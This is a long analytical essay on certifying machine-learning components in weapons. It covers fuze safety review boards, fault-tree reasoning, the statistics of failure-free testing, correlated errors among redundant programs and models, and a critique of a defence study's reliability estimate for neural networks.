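A fault tree contains only the failures that somebody thought of. One of Redington's examples of an unanticipated failure ended a 1997 Space Shuttle mission early. He traces it to a technician who was instructed to cut some strings with scissors and did not. No single standard fully explains how to build a fault tree for a fuze, and the working group was still drafting such a standard in September 2026.

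The physical tests use few fuzes. *Fuze and ISD Qualification*, a 2007 briefing on a draft joint guideline, calls for at least 30 units to undergo a sequence of vibration, temperature and humidity tests, and for only three to five in some of the others. The U.S. Army's *Guideline For Qualification of Fuzes, Safe and Arm (S&A) Devices* (2012) later set a minimum acceptable test series. If all 30 units pass, this shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in ten, so the tests cannot establish even the one-in-a-thousand figure for a single safeguard.

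The tests still provide more evidence than their number alone would indicate. Some are harsher than anything the munition should meet in service, so passing them shows a safety margin. Testers also disable one lock on an inert fuze and check that the other holds. This gives direct evidence that each lock works alone, although it cannot rule out a rare cause that defeats both.

### The review board

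In the US Army, the Fuze Safety Review Board judges whether this evidence is sufficient. *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* (Barth, 2026) describes it as an independent panel with a chairman, an executive secretary, seven voting members from different Army commands and 13 expert advisers. The Navy and the Air Force have similar bodies. Redington says that each board needs to know in detail how the fuze works, with "no secret sauce". If a machine learning model were part of the safety case, a company that kept its training data secret would have trouble meeting that condition.

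Janow reports that the board accepted a safety feature that departed from the standards in some fuzes that have to burst at a precise point in city fighting, perhaps after passing over friendly troops. The board relied on rigorous tests with another safeguard missing, a key component's good historical record, and an analysis showing that any credible accident would still have to defeat two features. Such exceptions depend on experts judging an argument rather than applying a formula.

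Janow calls the board's certificates mandatory before initial production and before fielding, but the flow chart of the board's process includes a decision by the official in charge of the programme on whether to go ahead without one. Boards are also under pressure to work faster. In a July 2025 memo summarised by Ostar-Exel and Picinic, the Secretary of War required weapons boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones. In November 2025 the Department of the Air Force (2025) changed its board's rules to provide a way to get reviews for urgent needs.

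### A small fault tree

Redington reports that, under the board's guidance, Army reviewers give software and microprocessor logic a failure probability of about 100 per cent in a fault tree. The analyst assumes that the software will do the wrong thing at the worst time, rather than estimating how often it fails, and then checks whether the rest of the fuze still meets the limit. If it does, nobody has to work out how the software could contribute to the accident being analysed, which might be too complicated anyway.

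The method works only when something else must also fail. Suppose a munition can explode before launch only if the trigger fires and safeguards A and B both fail. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins events that must all occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The table uses the 1965 figure of one failure in 2,500 for each physical safeguard and counts anything under software control as certain to fail.

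| What the software controls | Trigger | Safeguard A | Safeguard B | Explosion before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger only | 1 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 6.25 million |
| The trigger and safeguard B | 1 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 | 1 in 2,500 |
| The trigger and both safeguards | 1 | 1 | 1 | Certain |

The first design is well within the one-in-a-million limit. The second exceeds it by a factor of 400, even though it has the same number of parts and its software may be excellent.

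An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to cause the failure. If two programs could each fire the trigger, adding their probabilities of 1 would give 200 per cent, which Redington takes as a sign that the analyst doesn't understand the system. The correct formula subtracts the overlap, giving 1 + 1 − (1 × 1) = 1. The trigger is still certain to fire, so the result in the first row does not change, and adding ten more programs to the trigger would not change it either.

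Assuming that the software trigger will fire also makes the arming limits stricter in practice. In the gun barrel, the standard allows one fuze in 10,000 to arm but only one in a million to explode. If fuzes arm at the allowed rate, something has to stop 99 of every 100 armed fuzes from exploding, and the analyst can't count on the software trigger to do it. The designer must add another physical barrier or make early arming a hundred times rarer than the arming limit requires.

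### Keeping software away from the safeguards

The Army board generally advises limiting the use of safety-critical software. Janow explains how software can become safety-critical unintentionally. If a guidance computer only passes raw sensor data to the fuze, its software can stay outside the safety case. But if it processes data that a safeguard relies on, the computer becomes safety-critical, and certifying it is "expensive and cumbersome". If a fuze needs several logic devices, the board prefers that only one be safety-critical.

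Janow's 2012 briefing on revision F describes a stricter form of the same principle. Designers must isolate the safety features from every other process in the munition. Where they cannot, any component that helps enable a safety feature counts as part of the fuze and must meet the whole standard. The developer must also explain to the reviewers why isolation was impossible. A learned model that could influence a safeguard would therefore fall under the fuze standard, whatever its main purpose.

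The standard requires developers to analyse and test any software that directly controls a safety feature in enough detail to ensure that no design weakness or credible failure can compromise that feature. Reviewers can read conventional code and trace what each instruction does, but it is hard to see how they could give the same assurance about a large neural network. In practice, this requirement pushes designers to keep such a model well away from the safety features.

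### One configuration, one application

Each certificate covers only one application of the exact fuze configuration that the board reviewed. Janow complains that some contractors and Pentagon staff have implied to customers that an approved fuze will automatically receive a certificate for a different use. The 1998 wording of *MIL-STD-1316E* requires review of new designs, altered designs and new applications of old designs.

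For a learned model, retraining is an alteration. Fuze engineers are strict about small changes to critical materials. Fowler notes that even adding more binder to an approved explosive means qualifying it again, because the new mixture may behave differently. Retraining is harder to assess than a change of recipe because it can adjust numbers throughout the network, so extra training on snow scenes may also change how the model labels buses in summer. Engineers cannot isolate the altered part and show that the rest is unchanged. Under this rule, the improved Maven algorithm that developers produced during the Army exercises would count as a new configuration.

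Applied literally, the rule would make frequent updates almost impossible. Janow describes a process with quarterly reviews, and a team that retrained its model every week would produce 13 versions between reviews. Even a 30-day response would arrive about four versions late. The team could freeze the model and accept that it will grow out of date, or field versions that nobody has reviewed. The board reviews a modification only if it affects the safety system or a safety-critical item, so a model outside that boundary could change every day. But a model that decides which vehicle to attack is plainly critical to the safety of the people in the vehicles, even if it is not critical to the fuze.

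Moving a model to a new theatre of war would count as a new application. Fowler observes that when engineers reuse a safety device, its old and new operating environments seldom overlap completely, so they run a "delta" qualification to cover the differences. For a fuze, they can list most of the differences as physical quantities such as temperature, humidity, vibration and electromagnetic fields. For a targeting model, the differences include the local makes of truck, how families travel when they flee, and whatever the enemy has learned to use as a decoy. Nobody has a complete list of these differences, so engineers cannot be sure that the extra tests cover them.

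Distribution shift can also put a machine learning component in a new application without the component being moved, for instance when refugees start using a military road. A fuze certificate has no obvious equivalent, because the physics of a launch doesn't change when civilians change their behaviour.

### Containing a model that nobody trusts

The fuze engineers' method suggests that nobody needs to trust a learned model in a weapon if simple physical safeguards stand between the model and the harm. Engineers set the model's failure probability to 1 in the calculation, so a hidden flaw, a bad update or an enemy who has learned to fool the model cannot make the result worse, provided that none of them can reach the safeguards. The owner can retrain or replace the model without reopening this part of the argument, and reviewers can put all their effort into a few parts that they can take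 apart and test.

This claim is also modest, so it is easier to believe than a promise that a neural network is accurate to one part in a million. Its advocates can cite decades of fuzes that have kept their users safe on the same principle, including the Navy's 175,000 devices, and they don't have to wait for a theory of neural networks. Barth reports that modern fuzes already include artificial intelligence features for detecting targets. If the safeguards are truly separate, such a feature can misread its sensors before launch without endangering the crew.

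The argument is sound for the accident it addresses. A learned model in a fuze's trigger is no worse than any other software that the analyst already assumes will fail. The argument depends on real isolation, which designers must demonstrate in each case, but that is a familiar engineering problem, and an experienced board checks their work.

The standard's limits apply only until safe separation, or until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection", and do not cover the choice of target. Redington mentions a separate system safety board that considers reliability, unexploded munitions and the safety of troops under the flight path, but his list does not include whether the munition is heading for the right target.

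Suppose that a model labels a bus as a missile launcher and a missile flies towards it. In the fault tree for this attack, safeguards A and B each contribute a probability of 1, rather than the one in 2,500 used for an explosion before launch, because they always open on a correct launch, whatever the missile is aimed at. If the analyst also counts the model as certain to fail, the probability of a wrong attack is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The model and whoever checks its labels would have to provide the entire reduction from there to one in a million.

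## Software testing: how many failure-free trials a target needs

Testing does not destroy a learned model, so engineers could try to show that it meets a one-in-a-million limit by running it on enough labelled vehicles. A short calculation gives the number they need, and most proposals for using fewer vehicles depend on assumptions that are hard to test.

### Three divided by the number of trials

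Let p be the probability that a model labels a civilian vehicle as a launcher. The chance that it gets one vehicle right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n in a row right is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a perfect run becomes. The tester finds the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5 per cent of the time, and rules out anything higher:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- Taking natural logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
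- When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

At 95 per cent confidence, n trials without a failure show that the failure probability is below about 3/n. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. A similar calculation covers runs that include failures.

| Target | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures | Time to observe the failure-free sample at 1,000 vehicles an hour |
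|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 340 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials required by more than half. If a model makes one error in a planned run of three million vehicles, the upper bound on its error rate becomes about one in 630,000, which misses the target. The tester could continue for another 1.7 million vehicles, but allowing that extension makes the test easier to pass. A model with an error rate exactly at the target passes the original test 5 per cent of the time and the extended one about 7.6 per cent of the time, so a valid 95 per cent claim would need a still longer run. If the engineers retrain the model to remove the error, the earlier successes are much weaker evidence of the new version's reliability.

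The model's error rate also has to be far below the limit for the model to have a good chance of passing. A model that errs on one vehicle in ten million has only about a three-in-four chance of getting through three million without an error.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent draws from the operational profile. Three thousand frames of the same thirty trucks are closer to thirty trials than to 3,000, and thirty trials support a failure-rate limit of only one in ten. Every vehicle also needs a correct label. At ten seconds each, labelling three million vehicles would take one person about four working years. If the labellers made one mistake in a thousand, even a perfect model would appear to fail about 3,000 times, and somebody would have to check each case.

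### The 1993 argument against testing alone

Two papers published in 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument about software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control things like aircraft and reactors. Ordinary software doesn't wear out, and it handles a given input either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. But the inputs arrive unpredictably, so engineers can treat the failures as random events.

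Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a typical requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies of the system around the clock would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli then asked whether debugging could reach the target faster. Reliability growth models predict a program's later reliability from how its failure rate falls as bugs are fixed. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure rate dropped from 98 per cent of inputs to under 0.1 per cent as programmers removed bugs. They extended that trend to the failure rate an aircraft would need. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing, even if the trend held exactly.

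A program may be far more reliable than tests can show. These results depend on how often the program has to act. A flight-control computer may process ten inputs a second, and each is another chance to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a program with one input a day meets the same requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. They set such cases aside because real-time systems are rarely so slow.

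A targeting model with a limit of one error per million vehicles is closer to this exception than to the flight computer. At a tenth of a second per image, one computer could process three million images in three and a half days. The hard part is collecting images of three million representative vehicles and establishing what each vehicle was. A limit of one error per billion would be infeasible to test even at that speed.

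Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as test results come in. They showed that if the assessor starts with no useful information and the system runs for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t).

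A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 99 per cent chance of running another ten without failure, an even chance of running another thousand, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of running another million. The formula assumes a constant failure rate and tests that resemble use. It also treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible at the start, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is unrealistic. They argue that representing ignorance differently would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

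Their paper also examines other evidence engineers might offer, such as a good development process or a long history of small improvements. All of it helps a little. Mathematical proof looks the most promising because it can cover every input at once, but it only shows that a program matches a formal description. Nobody has a formal description of what a missile launcher looks like in every image, so target recognition can't be proved correct this way.

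### What regulators did about it

Civil aviation kept its strict targets but stopped requiring statistical proof that software met them. Littlewood and Strigini quote the industry's certification guidance, which relies on good development practice because no available method gives trustworthy enough numbers. When Britain certified the Airbus A320, which depended on flight-critical software, the head of avionics at its aviation authority acknowledged that the authority could not fully verify that software. *Design for Validation*, which quotes him, recommends building systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

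Draft guidance from British nuclear regulators told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Any further reliability has to come from other safety mechanisms. Testers can check the 1-in-10,000 figure, because about 30,000 failure-free demands would support it. The rule resembles the fuze reviewers' assumption that software will always fail, except that it gives good software some credit.

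According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that merely following a standard instead, where quantification is possible, may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk. His position is compatible with the 1993 papers, which rule out testing as a way to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion but treat one in a thousand as readily achievable.

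### How much testing prior evidence can save

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system needs fewer tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much prior trust a short test requires. Suppose a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. In their most favourable example, the assessor must have put that chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

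Describing a complete set of prior beliefs is also difficult, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem by requiring only one or two statements of belief from the assessor, then using the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

For example, an assessor may be 90 per cent sure, before any testing, that a model's failure probability is no higher than one in ten million. The requirement is one in a million. The worst case consistent with that belief puts the 90 per cent at exactly one in ten million. It puts the other 10 per cent just above one in a million, where an unacceptable model is hardest to expose. After n successes, the remaining doubt is:

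0.1 × e^(−n/1,000,000) ÷ [0.1 × e^(−n/1,000,000) + 0.9 × e^(−n/10,000,000)]

The doubt falls to 5 per cent after about 830,000 successes, whereas the 3/n rule requires three million. The size of this reduction depends heavily on the starting belief.

| Confidence before testing that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10 million | Failure-free trials needed for 95 per cent confidence in 1 in a million |
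|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 94% | 210,000 |

An assessor who starts with 94 per cent confidence can skip most of the testing but is already close to the required 95 per cent, while starting at 50 per cent does not reduce the testing at all.

The assessor also needs a reason for the starting belief, which could be the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give the 90 per cent in the example. But each success would have to be a model known to fail no more than once in ten million trials, and confirming that by tests alone takes 30 million trials per model. The developer would need 240 million trials to establish a record that saves about two million. Prior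 evidence is more useful when it comes from a source other than more testing, as it does for warhead materials with known behaviour in fires.

### Separate programs, shared mistakes

Warhead and fuze designers avoid most of this testing by multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer.

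In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Each program read simulated radar reflections, checked them against fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a version without discussing it with the others. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million cases.

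Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software research blog. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes, which came from the geometry of the problem. Some forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Experienced programmers might have made fewer of these mistakes, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults. Knight and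 Leveson limited their conclusion to this application. They did not dismiss N-version programming, but said it might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts.

Programs can fail together even if their authors work separately, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 5 per cent of snowy images and never on anything else, and 2 per cent of images are snowy. Each program then fails on one in 1,000 images overall. If their failures on snowy images are unrelated, both fail on 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 of all images, or one in 20,000. Multiplying the two overall rates would give one in a million, which is 50 times too low.

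Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They requested 69 versions, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the original 200-test screening. More than half of those never failed in a million cases. Even so, two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs, in all three languages, drew the wrong circle around three points.

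Voting still gave a useful improvement. Single versions failed 387 times per million on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. If the versions had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been below one per million, so an engineer who multiplied the failure rates would have overstated the benefit several hundredfold.

### Whether two models count as two safeguards

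Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that learned models share mistakes too, though it measures this in several ways that are easy to confuse.

The work closest to targeting is *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, in which Nagao and Machida (2026) ran up to five object detectors on images from a driving simulator. One detector made errors on 19 per cent of objects, counting both missed objects and false detections, while all five made errors together on only 4 per cent. But the first two detectors shared errors on nearly 10 per cent, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Two detectors from the same family shared errors on 16 per cent of objects, compared with 7 per cent for two with different designs.

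Requiring every model to identify a launcher before an attack would prevent some wrongful attacks, but the system would also miss more launchers. One detector handled 81 per cent of objects correctly, while all five were correct on the same object only 63 per cent of the time.

Combining classifiers of different designs cannot help when the data lack the information needed to tell two things apart. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier to identify land cover in an aerial image that records many wavelengths of light. They repeated the training five times. All ten classifiers mislabelled the same 1,156 pixels every time, out of about 39,000. If ten classifiers each mislabelled 40 per cent of pixels independently, all ten would be wrong on only about four pixels in a sample that size. In one run that the researchers examined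 in detail, most of the shared errors confused types of land cover that looked alike at the recorded wavelengths. For such cases, a different sensor would be a better second safeguard than another classifier.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had built the models. If this holds for targeting models, buying the two best ones available may be a poor way to get independent errors.

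A vote among many models can even be less accurate than the best of them alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority often chose a plausible wrong one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

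Running one model twice is weaker still. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether six models that interpret images could follow a path and list the colours along it. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong list 42 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

Two models that always make the same mistake when both fail may still rarely fail together, so agreement between wrong answers does not by itself show how often both are wrong. The relevant figure for targeting is the share of civilian vehicles that both models label as launchers. None of these studies measures that share, and all of them involve error rates far above one in a million.

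People may make a better second check. *LAION-C* (2025) compared the errors of people and vision models on distorted images. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images, the scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. So people and models often fail on different images, but their errors still overlap more than independent errors would. The people in the study also judged the images for themselves, unlike an analyst checking a truck that a model has already labelled.

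Engineers can avoid guessing about independence by running both safeguards on the same vehicles and counting joint failures. The pair then counts as one system, and a one-in-a-million claim again needs three million trials. Butler and Finelli explain why a smaller test could mislead. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail together once in ten million hours. That is a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, but a 100-year test would probably not include a joint failure. Experiments can therefore refute independence when failures are common, but cannot confirm it when failures must be extremely rare.

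### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Simulation offers as many trials as a computer can run, with the right answer known for each. A simulator could show a model three billion civilian vehicles, and if the model made no errors, the 3/n rule would give a bound of one in a billion. That bound would apply only to simulated vehicles. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for this kind of gap, by assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the evidence is false. If the simulator misrepresents one real vehicle in 10,000, the cautious bound is no lower than about one in 10,000, however many simulated vehicles the model gets right.

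That may be too harsh, because the model could handle many of the misrepresented vehicles correctly. Engineers could count this in the model's favor only after finding such vehicles in the real world and testing the model on them. Simulation is still a good way to find failures, since a model that makes a mistake on a realistic simulated bus may also make it on real buses.

Rare-event sampling reduces the number of trials by concentrating them where failures are likely, then correcting for how rare those situations are. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is half covered by camouflage netting, and engineers suspect the netting causes false labels. If they test 3,000 netted vehicles without an error, the failure probability for such vehicles is below one in 1,000. Netted vehicles then account for no more than one failure per million vehicles overall. Showing this with ordinary traffic would have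 taken about three million trials.

But the other 999 vehicles in every 1,000 also need evidence. If the engineers know nothing more about them, showing that they contribute less than one failure per million still takes about three million trials. The method saves testing only to the extent that engineers know where the failures are. It also depends on the operational profile. If netting is ten times as common in war as the profile assumes, its possible contribution to the failure rate rises tenfold.

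Splitting, another version of the method, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Suppose a model calls a vehicle a launcher when its score passes 0.9. Engineers first estimate how often a simulated civilian vehicle scores above some low level. They then generate variations on the vehicles that did, estimate what fraction of those pass the next level, and repeat until the level is 0.9. If one in ten gets through each of six stages, the failure probability is one in a million, and a few thousand trials per stage may be enough to estimate it. The stage probabilities can be multiplied even if the stages aren't independent, because each stage counts only cases that passed the one before. The engineers need a simulator that produces realistic variations and a score that rises gradually as a case approaches failure.

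Researchers have also tried to predict rare failures by extrapolating from near misses in ordinary samples. Suppose that among 100,000 civilian vehicles, 1,000 score above 0.5, 100 above 0.6 and 10 above 0.7. If the number keeps falling tenfold with each step of 0.1, about one vehicle in a million will score above 0.9. This estimate takes 100,000 trials instead of millions.

It fails if some vehicles do not follow the pattern. One unusual type of bus might make up one vehicle in 200,000 and always score 0.95. The true failure rate would then be about six in a million, but a sample of 100,000 vehicles would have about a 61 per cent chance of containing no such bus. The near misses in that sample would look regular, with no sign of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini made a related objection about conventional software, where a tiny change of input can produce a completely different result.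 Neural networks usually have smoother scores, which makes the newer methods more reasonable for them, but they can still have a separate group of confident errors.

A British defence study used another source of evidence, local robustness, or how consistent a network's answers remain when an image changes slightly.

### Tests that resemble the use

All of these methods need tests, or weights, that match the operational profile, and a mismatch can be hard to notice. Faghih and colleagues found an example in their own discipline, where researchers often split the pixels of one image at random into a training set and a test set. In the image they studied, this put nearly half of the test pixels next to a training pixel, often in the same crop field. When they separated the two sets properly and kept the amount of training data the same, every classifier did worse. The average score fell from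 0.93 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one classifier dropped from third place to eighth.

A targeting model could have the same problem if its developers took training and test images from the same flights. Testing it on a million of those images might still reveal little about how it would perform in a different town. Driverless-car companies can at least collect evidence on the roads where their cars will operate, but an army cannot collect evidence from a future war.

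An opponent creates a more basic difficulty, because the 3/n rule assumes that inputs arrive at random. Suppose a model mislabels one ordinary vehicle in a million, and an enemy discovers a paint pattern that always makes the model overlook a launcher or mistake a bus for one. If the enemy paints one vehicle in 10,000 this way, the overall failure rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the measured rate. More tests on ordinary traffic would not reveal the problem.

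Engineers can hire people to attack the model before an enemy does, then try to repair the weaknesses they find. But a thousand failed attacks do not show that the next has less than a three-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding. The next attacker may have a better method, more time or a captured copy of the model, and can use a successful pattern on every vehicle available.

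## A British defence study that estimated a neural network's failure probability

A neural network that labels a photograph of a bus correctly may mislabel it when the light changes slightly or the camera adds noise. Ordinary tests provide little evidence about this, because they cover only the images the testers have. Dong, Huang and colleagues tried to address this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) by testing networks on many small variations of each image and combining the results into a single failure probability. Two of the researchers worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which also helped pay for the study. As far as the team knew, no earlier reliability estimate for machine learning had accounted for both the operational profile and small changes to the input.

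### From small regions to one probability

The researchers first demonstrated the method on a simple problem set by the company Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points on a square into two classes. They estimated the chance that the model would misclassify the next point it received, in four steps:

1. They divided the square into 62,500 small cells. Judging by the distances between points of different classes, cells of that size should each contain only one class.
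2. They estimated how often the next point would fall in each cell, by smoothing the collected points into a continuous surface. A cell with no points of its own still gets some probability if there are many points nearby.
3. They estimated how often the model errs in each cell, by generating random points there and counting the wrong answers.
4. They multiplied the two estimates for each cell and added up the results.

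If Opᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance that the model errs on an input in that cell, the failure probability is the sum of Opᵢ × λᵢ over all cells.

Suppose there were only three cells, which received 90, 9 and 1 per cent of inputs, and the model's error rates in them were 0, 1 and 20 per cent. The failure probability would be 0 + 0.0009 + 0.002, or 0.29 per cent, with more than two-thirds of it coming from the third cell. If that cell actually received 2 per cent of inputs and the first cell 89 per cent, the failure probability would rise to 0.49 per cent.

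Both estimates for each cell are uncertain, so the researchers also calculated a variance for the total. Their upper bound at 97.5 per cent confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations. For the square, they reported a failure probability of 0.489 per cent and an upper bound of 0.490 per cent.

That margin looks too narrow. The study gives the variance as 0.000004, which means a standard deviation of 0.002. With that value, the study's formula gives an upper bound of about 0.88 per cent. The published bound is correct only if the figure labelled as a variance is a standard deviation.

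The estimate may also be too low, because the same model misclassified 1.8 per cent of the points in an ordinary test. If those points followed the operational profile, their error rate directly estimates the same probability, and it is nearly four times as high. Dong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the model copes well with small changes.

A less flattering explanation is that the method partly checked the model against its own answers. Many cells contained no labelled points, so the researchers took the model's most common answer in such a cell as the correct one. If the model was wrong throughout an empty cell, the method recorded no errors there. Results from two other artificial data sets fit this explanation. The test error was nearly ten times the estimate where data were sparse and more cells were presumably empty, but only one and a half times the estimate where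 data were dense.

### Pictures instead of points

Images contain too many numbers to divide into cells this way. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and splitting the range of each in two would produce 2^196,608 cells, a figure with more than 59,000 digits.

For pictures, the researchers therefore examined only small regions around images they already had. To judge how common each kind of image was, they used a second neural network to compress every image into 8 or 16 numbers, then measured how densely the compressed images clustered. They looked for rare errors within each region using splitting, which estimates a small probability in stages.

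The researchers tried this on two standard research collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. For each, they trained one model in the ordinary way and a second, "hardened" model on deliberately altered images, to make it harder to mislead.

| Model | Errors on ordinary test images | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.047%, or 1 in 2,100 |
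| Digits, hardened | 2.1% | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, hardened | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the ordinary digit model, the estimate is about fifty times lower than the test error. When the researchers gave every region equal weight, the estimate was higher than the test error, so the low figure comes from the weights. These seem to count each image's frequency twice. If one kind of image is ten times as common as another, a representative collection already contains ten times as many examples of it, and giving each example ten times the weight makes that kind count a hundred times as much. The square doesn't have this problem because each cell appears only once.

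The ordinary photograph model has the opposite problem, with an estimate almost four times its test error. The researchers assumed that all variations within a region are equally likely, so each pixel can become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range, regardless of its neighbours. Real changes are rarely like that. A shadow, for example, darkens a whole patch of pixels together. Much of the estimated 31.5 per cent may therefore come from images that no camera would produce.

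The choice of model depends on this assumption. The hardened photograph model has about twice the ordinary test error of the other, but about a third of the estimated failure probability. A buyer would need to know which variations occur in use to choose sensibly between them.

The researchers also checked their method on a hospital decision tool, where it gave results equivalent to those from 100,000 random samples. That supports the calculation for a small model with 11 inputs, but the difficulties with images arise because images have many thousands of inputs.

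### An underwater vehicle in a simulated tank

The main case study concerned a small underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and then docks by itself. Dong and colleagues built a simulated version with a neural network that recognises six objects: the docking cage, a pipe, a floating ball, an oil barrel and two kinds of gas container. They trained the network on images from a simulated pool and ran the missions in a simulated wave tank.

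Before estimating the network's reliability, the researchers worked out how its mistakes could do harm. They used a hazard and operability study, in which experts go through the data that pass between a system's parts and ask what would happen if each item were late, missing or wrong. They put the resulting chains of events into a fault tree. In one chain, the network misclassifies an object and the vehicle then comes too close to the equipment it is inspecting. In principle, engineers can work backwards through the tree from a tolerable accident rate to the highest acceptable error rate for the network.

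The researchers had no tolerable accident rate to start from. They suggested basing one on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but noted that the records might not exist. They plotted the network's estimated failure probability on a graph without stating it as a number. The study therefore shows how these figures would be used together, but it does not establish that this vehicle was safe enough for any particular task.

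The estimate also covers only classification. The researchers left locating an object, detecting it in time and tracking it for later work, and they removed images that contained more than one object. A targeting model would need evidence on those functions and on images with several objects, since a correct label attached to the wrong building could still lead to a wrongful attack.

A second case study used a physical ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Hardening the robot's network lowered its average precision, a 0-to-1 score for finding and labelling objects, from 0.99 to 0.80. The score for one-way signs fell to 0.52. The researchers concluded that hardening can make a model less reliable overall.

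### The assumptions behind the estimate

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions and discuss their weaknesses. They accept, for example, that the images may not represent the operational profile, because developers often collect similar numbers of each class. A dataset with as many launchers as buses poorly represents a road where one vehicle in 10,000 is a launcher. They propose correcting the class balance with expert knowledge, historical data or simulation, which may work less well for a future war than for traffic signs.

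The researchers also assume that images of different things always differ by some minimum amount, so that every image in a small enough region has the same correct label. They estimate this minimum from the closest pair of images in their collection, and adding images can lower the estimate but not raise it. Camouflage is meant to reduce the difference, so a launcher under netting may look very much like a covered lorry. A region around an image of one could then include images of the other.

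The calculation also treats the estimates for different regions as independent, which the researchers call hard to justify in practice. For images, it assumes that the only important uncertainty comes from sampling regions instead of examining all of them. The stated upper bound therefore does not account for error in the weights or in the error rates within regions, which are the least certain parts of the estimate.

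The researchers doubted that any other method at the time was as rigorous but relied on weaker assumptions. They may well have been right, but that doesn't make their figures accurate enough to compare with a limit of one in a million.

### Has later work produced a useful bound?

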